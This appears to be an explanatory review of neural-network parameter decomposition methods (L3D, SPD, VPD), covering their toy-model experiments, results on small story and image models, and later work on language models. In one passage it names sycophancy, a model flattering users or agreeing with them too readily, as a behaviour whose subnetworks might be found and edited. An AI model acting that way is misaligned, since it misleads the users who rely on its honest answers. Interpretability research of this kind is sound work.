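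The circuits in that model share no parameters. Circuits in real networks probably do, since a network with separate parameters for each circuit could hold fewer of them. Chrisman and colleagues therefore built a second model with ten inputs and ten outputs, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. They drew the 100 coefficients at random from between 0 and 3. In this model, several circuits use each parameter that leads to an output. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, with an error of 6.4 percent. The team also estimated the coefficients by multiplying the parameters along each subnetwork's strongest path, and the estimates correlated strongly with the true values (r² = 0.92). Because L3D rescales its subnetworks, this comparison tests only the coefficients' relative sizes.

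Each of those circuits has rank 1, the simplest kind. For the third model, the team used 30 inputs in six groups of five and made the inputs in each group switch on and off together, so that each circuit should have rank 5. L3D was given eight subnetworks and used six, one per group. The two unused ones still helped, because without them training often got stuck on a poor solution. But rank-1 subnetworks reproduced the gradients nearly as well as rank-5 ones, so while the model was a fair test of whether L3D can group inputs that belong together, it was a weak test of whether L3D can handle circuits that need a higher rank.

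The fourth model squares each of its five inputs, using four hidden layers of ten neurons. Its outputs depend on its parameters in a more complicated way than those of the other models do. With five rank-2 subnetworks, L3D again found one for each input, but the error was 32 percent.

Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of that error to k, a setting they never changed. At k = 0.1, L3D keeps a tenth of the entries in a batch, which with only 5 subnetworks is an average of half a subnetwork per input. Even with perfect subnetworks, some gradients might then have none to reproduce them. The team suggests a k of at least 0.2 for this model, which would allow an average of one subnetwork per input.

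The sparsity of the inputs, which the team set to 0.05, may also be part of the explanation. If this is the chance that any one value is active, an average sample has only 0.25 active values, which is below the limit of half a subnetwork. The low rank could also have contributed, since the team had no particular reason to expect low-rank circuits here.

In a further experiment with rank-1 subnetworks, the error fell as their number rose from 3 to 15. With three, each still specialized in a single input, which left two inputs without a subnetwork. But at a constant k, L3D can use more subnetworks per input when the set is larger, so it is unclear which change helped. The cause of the drop from 19 to 6.4 percent between the first two models is unclear for the same reason. Chrisman and colleagues expected a drop because a model with more dimensions has more room for directions that barely overlap,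 but the second model also had twice as many subnetworks, so L3D could use twice as many per input.

### Changing one computation at a time

If a subnetwork is a separate circuit, moving the parameters along it should change one computation without affecting the others. The team tested this on the superposition model and the squaring model, with 1,000 inputs each. In the superposition model, moving along a subnetwork mostly changed the output for its own input, with small effects on inputs that overlapped with it. A large enough move stopped the model from copying that input at all.

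The squaring model is the more informative case because it is far from linear, so local estimates could easily fail. Moving along one subnetwork still changed the intended output a lot and the others only slightly. Very large moves began to disturb the other outputs, though much less than the intended one. When the team moved along two subnetworks at once, the two outputs changed almost independently.

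These results support L3D's reliance on local estimates, at least for networks of this size. But each circuit in the squaring model has its own output. In a language model, many circuits contribute to the choice of the next word, so changing one without side effects is likely to be harder. The team did not report this kind of test on either of its real models.

### A story model and an image model

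The language model was TinyStories-8M, which has about eight million parameters and writes simple children's stories. Chrisman and colleagues split one of its attention blocks, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, into 100 subnetworks. They chose attention because sparse dictionary learning has had trouble with it. They trained L3D on 10,000 snippets of 16 tokens (words or parts of words), and the error was 40 percent. They suspect 100 subnetworks were too few.

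To find out what a subnetwork did, the team looked at the texts it affected most and the next words whose scores it changed most. One subnetwork affected texts ending in "Thank", and the word whose score it changed most was "you". L3D used it for 2.3 percent of samples. Another appeared after "Once upon", and a third after a character "shook his", where the next word is usually "head". A less obvious one responded to the end of a line of dialogue, after which the story often names a character.

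The team says it cherry-picked the ten subnetworks in the main text. An appendix lists all the active ones, some of which are harder to interpret. For one, the top texts include "claps her", "sit next to each" and "He wanted to be", and the most affected words are "hands", "other" and "friends". These may all involve more than one of something, but a reader looking for a pattern can easily find one that isn't there. Chrisman and colleagues read the examples and judged most of the full set to be interpretable, without a blind test or a comparison with another method.

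For the image model, MobileNetV3-Small, the team trained L3D on 10,000 small photographs. The reconstruction error was lower, at 23 percent, but 40 percent of the 100 subnetworks were never used. Some of the others responded to certain animal faces, colors or backgrounds, but many had no obvious theme, so a low error evidently doesn't guarantee that people can understand the result. The team suggested adding a term to the training loss to bring unused subnetworks back into use, and using pixel attribution to show which part of a photograph a subnetwork depends on.

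According to the paper's main text, the team used block 7 of the story model and block 4 of the image model. The appendix, which lists the parameters by their names in the code, reverses the two numbers. The main text is probably wrong, because the team says it chose a middle block, and block 7 would be the last of the story model's eight blocks, which are numbered from 0.

### The team's own doubts and proposals

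Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey attribute many of these problems to tuning. They used nearly the same settings throughout and little computing power on the real models, and they chose the ranks somewhat arbitrarily. They hope theoretical work on how many circuits can share a set of parameters will better guide the choice of ranks.

They are less confident about local gradients. Using random outputs as references might average out some of the irregularities in the loss landscape, but certain circuits could still be too irregular for any gradient to describe. They suggest studying the part of the gradients that L3D does not reconstruct and sorting it into types, which would show where the method fails. They have no remedy if a future training method packs circuits more tightly, which would make gradients less reliable and could leave few circuits sparsely active.

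The three authors also ask, but don't settle, whether their definition of a circuit is too restrictive, since it requires a circuit to be sparsely active and to move the output toward or away from outputs the model normally gives.

The team's main proposal for L3D, which it has not tried, is a more selective kind of fine-tuning (further training to change a model's behavior). Suppose L3D found the subnetworks behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Developers could freeze the original parameters and train only how far the model moves along those subnetworks. This should limit side effects, and developers could compare the results with those of steering vectors.

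L3D could also search for a particular circuit. Researchers would pair each input with one that differs only in the behavior of interest, rather than with a random reference, or compare two models' outputs for the same input.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Chrisman's co-authors then took a different approach. Less than three months after the L3D paper, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced SPD, a successor to APD, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They thank Chrisman for comments on a draft.

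SPD writes each of a network's parameter matrices as a sum of rank-1 pieces called subcomponents. For every input, small helper networks estimate how important each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1. SPD then ablates the subcomponents, which means shrinking them or removing them altogether, by random amounts. If g is the estimated importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by

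m = g + (1 − g) r

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 keeps its full size. At 0.95 it can lose up to 5 percent of its size, and at 0 it can lose up to all of it. Training rewards low importance scores but also requires the ablated network to give nearly the same output as the original. A subcomponent can therefore get a low score only if the network can do without it.

SPD differs from L3D mainly by running the changed network, which lets it detect the large-scale and joint effects that gradients can miss. SPD also has no equivalent of k. Bushnaq and colleagues criticize APD for requiring a guess at how many components each input uses, and L3D's trouble with the squaring model suggests that it has the same weakness. SPD still needs a setting for how strongly to penalize importance, but they found that the exact value of this setting matters much less.

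SPD also partly answers the L3D team's question about circuits that a network uses for every input. In one toy model, the researchers inserted a step that only passes its input along. SPD represented this step with subcomponents that were active almost all the time, so its components can include circuits of this kind.

L3D also has an advantage over SPD in that its subnetworks can extend across layers. They can also have a rank above 1, as Christensen and Smith (2025) point out in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. Each SPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so researchers have to group subcomponents afterward to recover a larger circuit.

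It is unknown whether L3D or SPD works better, because no published head-to-head test has been found. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the two only in words, as do Christensen and Smith. Both methods recovered one component per input on a superposition model with five inputs and two hidden dimensions. SPD's components matched the true directions almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, where 1 means identical directions. L3D's were "nearly perfectly parallel", so this model is too easy to show which method is better. The reconstruction errors can't be compared either, because L3D's are errors in gradients and SPD's are errors in parameters and outputs. L3D's code is public, and a comparison on harder toy models should not require much compute.

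### From toy models to language models

Later researchers have mostly built on SPD. Christensen and Smith applied it to GPT-2-small, an early language model from OpenAI, using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two subcomponents made the model much less likely to name the right sport. Vigouroux and Sharkey later found a weakness in using so few examples. When they did the same with two prompts of their own, removing the resulting subcomponents badly disrupted the model's predictions for other text.

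In 2026, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) produced the first full decomposition of a language model. The random ablations used in SPD rarely include the most damaging combination, so VPD searches for it. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to and from activations and split the rest into 9,972 active subcomponents. The model needed an average of 205 of these for each token.

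In one of their examples, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The researchers found six subcomponents that raised this to 0.895 on their own, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when the search set the other subcomponents to the most damaging levels. A more demanding version of the analysis kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under the same kind of search was 0.443. L3D has no comparable check, so a subnetwork that looks complete could be missing much of the computation.

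With random ablations, the model decomposed by VPD predicted text only as well as the original had after about 27 percent of its training. With only the important subcomponents switched on, it did as well as the original had after between 8 and 12 percent. A longer search also found ablations that ruined the output.

The researchers edited the model by hand, changing one subcomponent so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects, even though they had picked a task that suited VPD. They now suggest combining the two methods by fine-tuning only chosen subcomponents, which is close to what Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey had proposed for L3D.

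In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues cite L3D as a parameter decomposition method but place it outside the "ablation-based" family of APD and SPD. They mainly compare VPD with transcoders. Vigouroux and Sharkey trace the field from APD through SPD to VPD and leave L3D out. Chrisman is not an author of any of these later papers.

The four-layer model was still the largest anyone had fully decomposed when Vigouroux and Sharkey wrote in July 2026. Their method can handle a larger model because it decomposes only part of it. In a 12-layer model, they located the subcomponents that complete two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Swapping the outputs of a few subcomponents made the model give each line the other's ending and had little effect on other text. Their method has much the same purpose as the L3D team's idea of searching for particular circuits,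 but it uses ablation rather than gradients.

Researchers disagree about how soon full decomposition will work on large models. In a forum post about VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes an alternative, reports that VPD's results on larger models are uninterpretable and poor for editing. Sharkey raises a more basic doubt in his MATS mentor profile, *Lee Sharkey*. He says his team looks for the shortest description of a network but is not yet confident that it has the right type of description. He suspects that part of the answer is curved surfaces called manifolds, which might describe a network's computations more concisely than a list of separate subcomponents.
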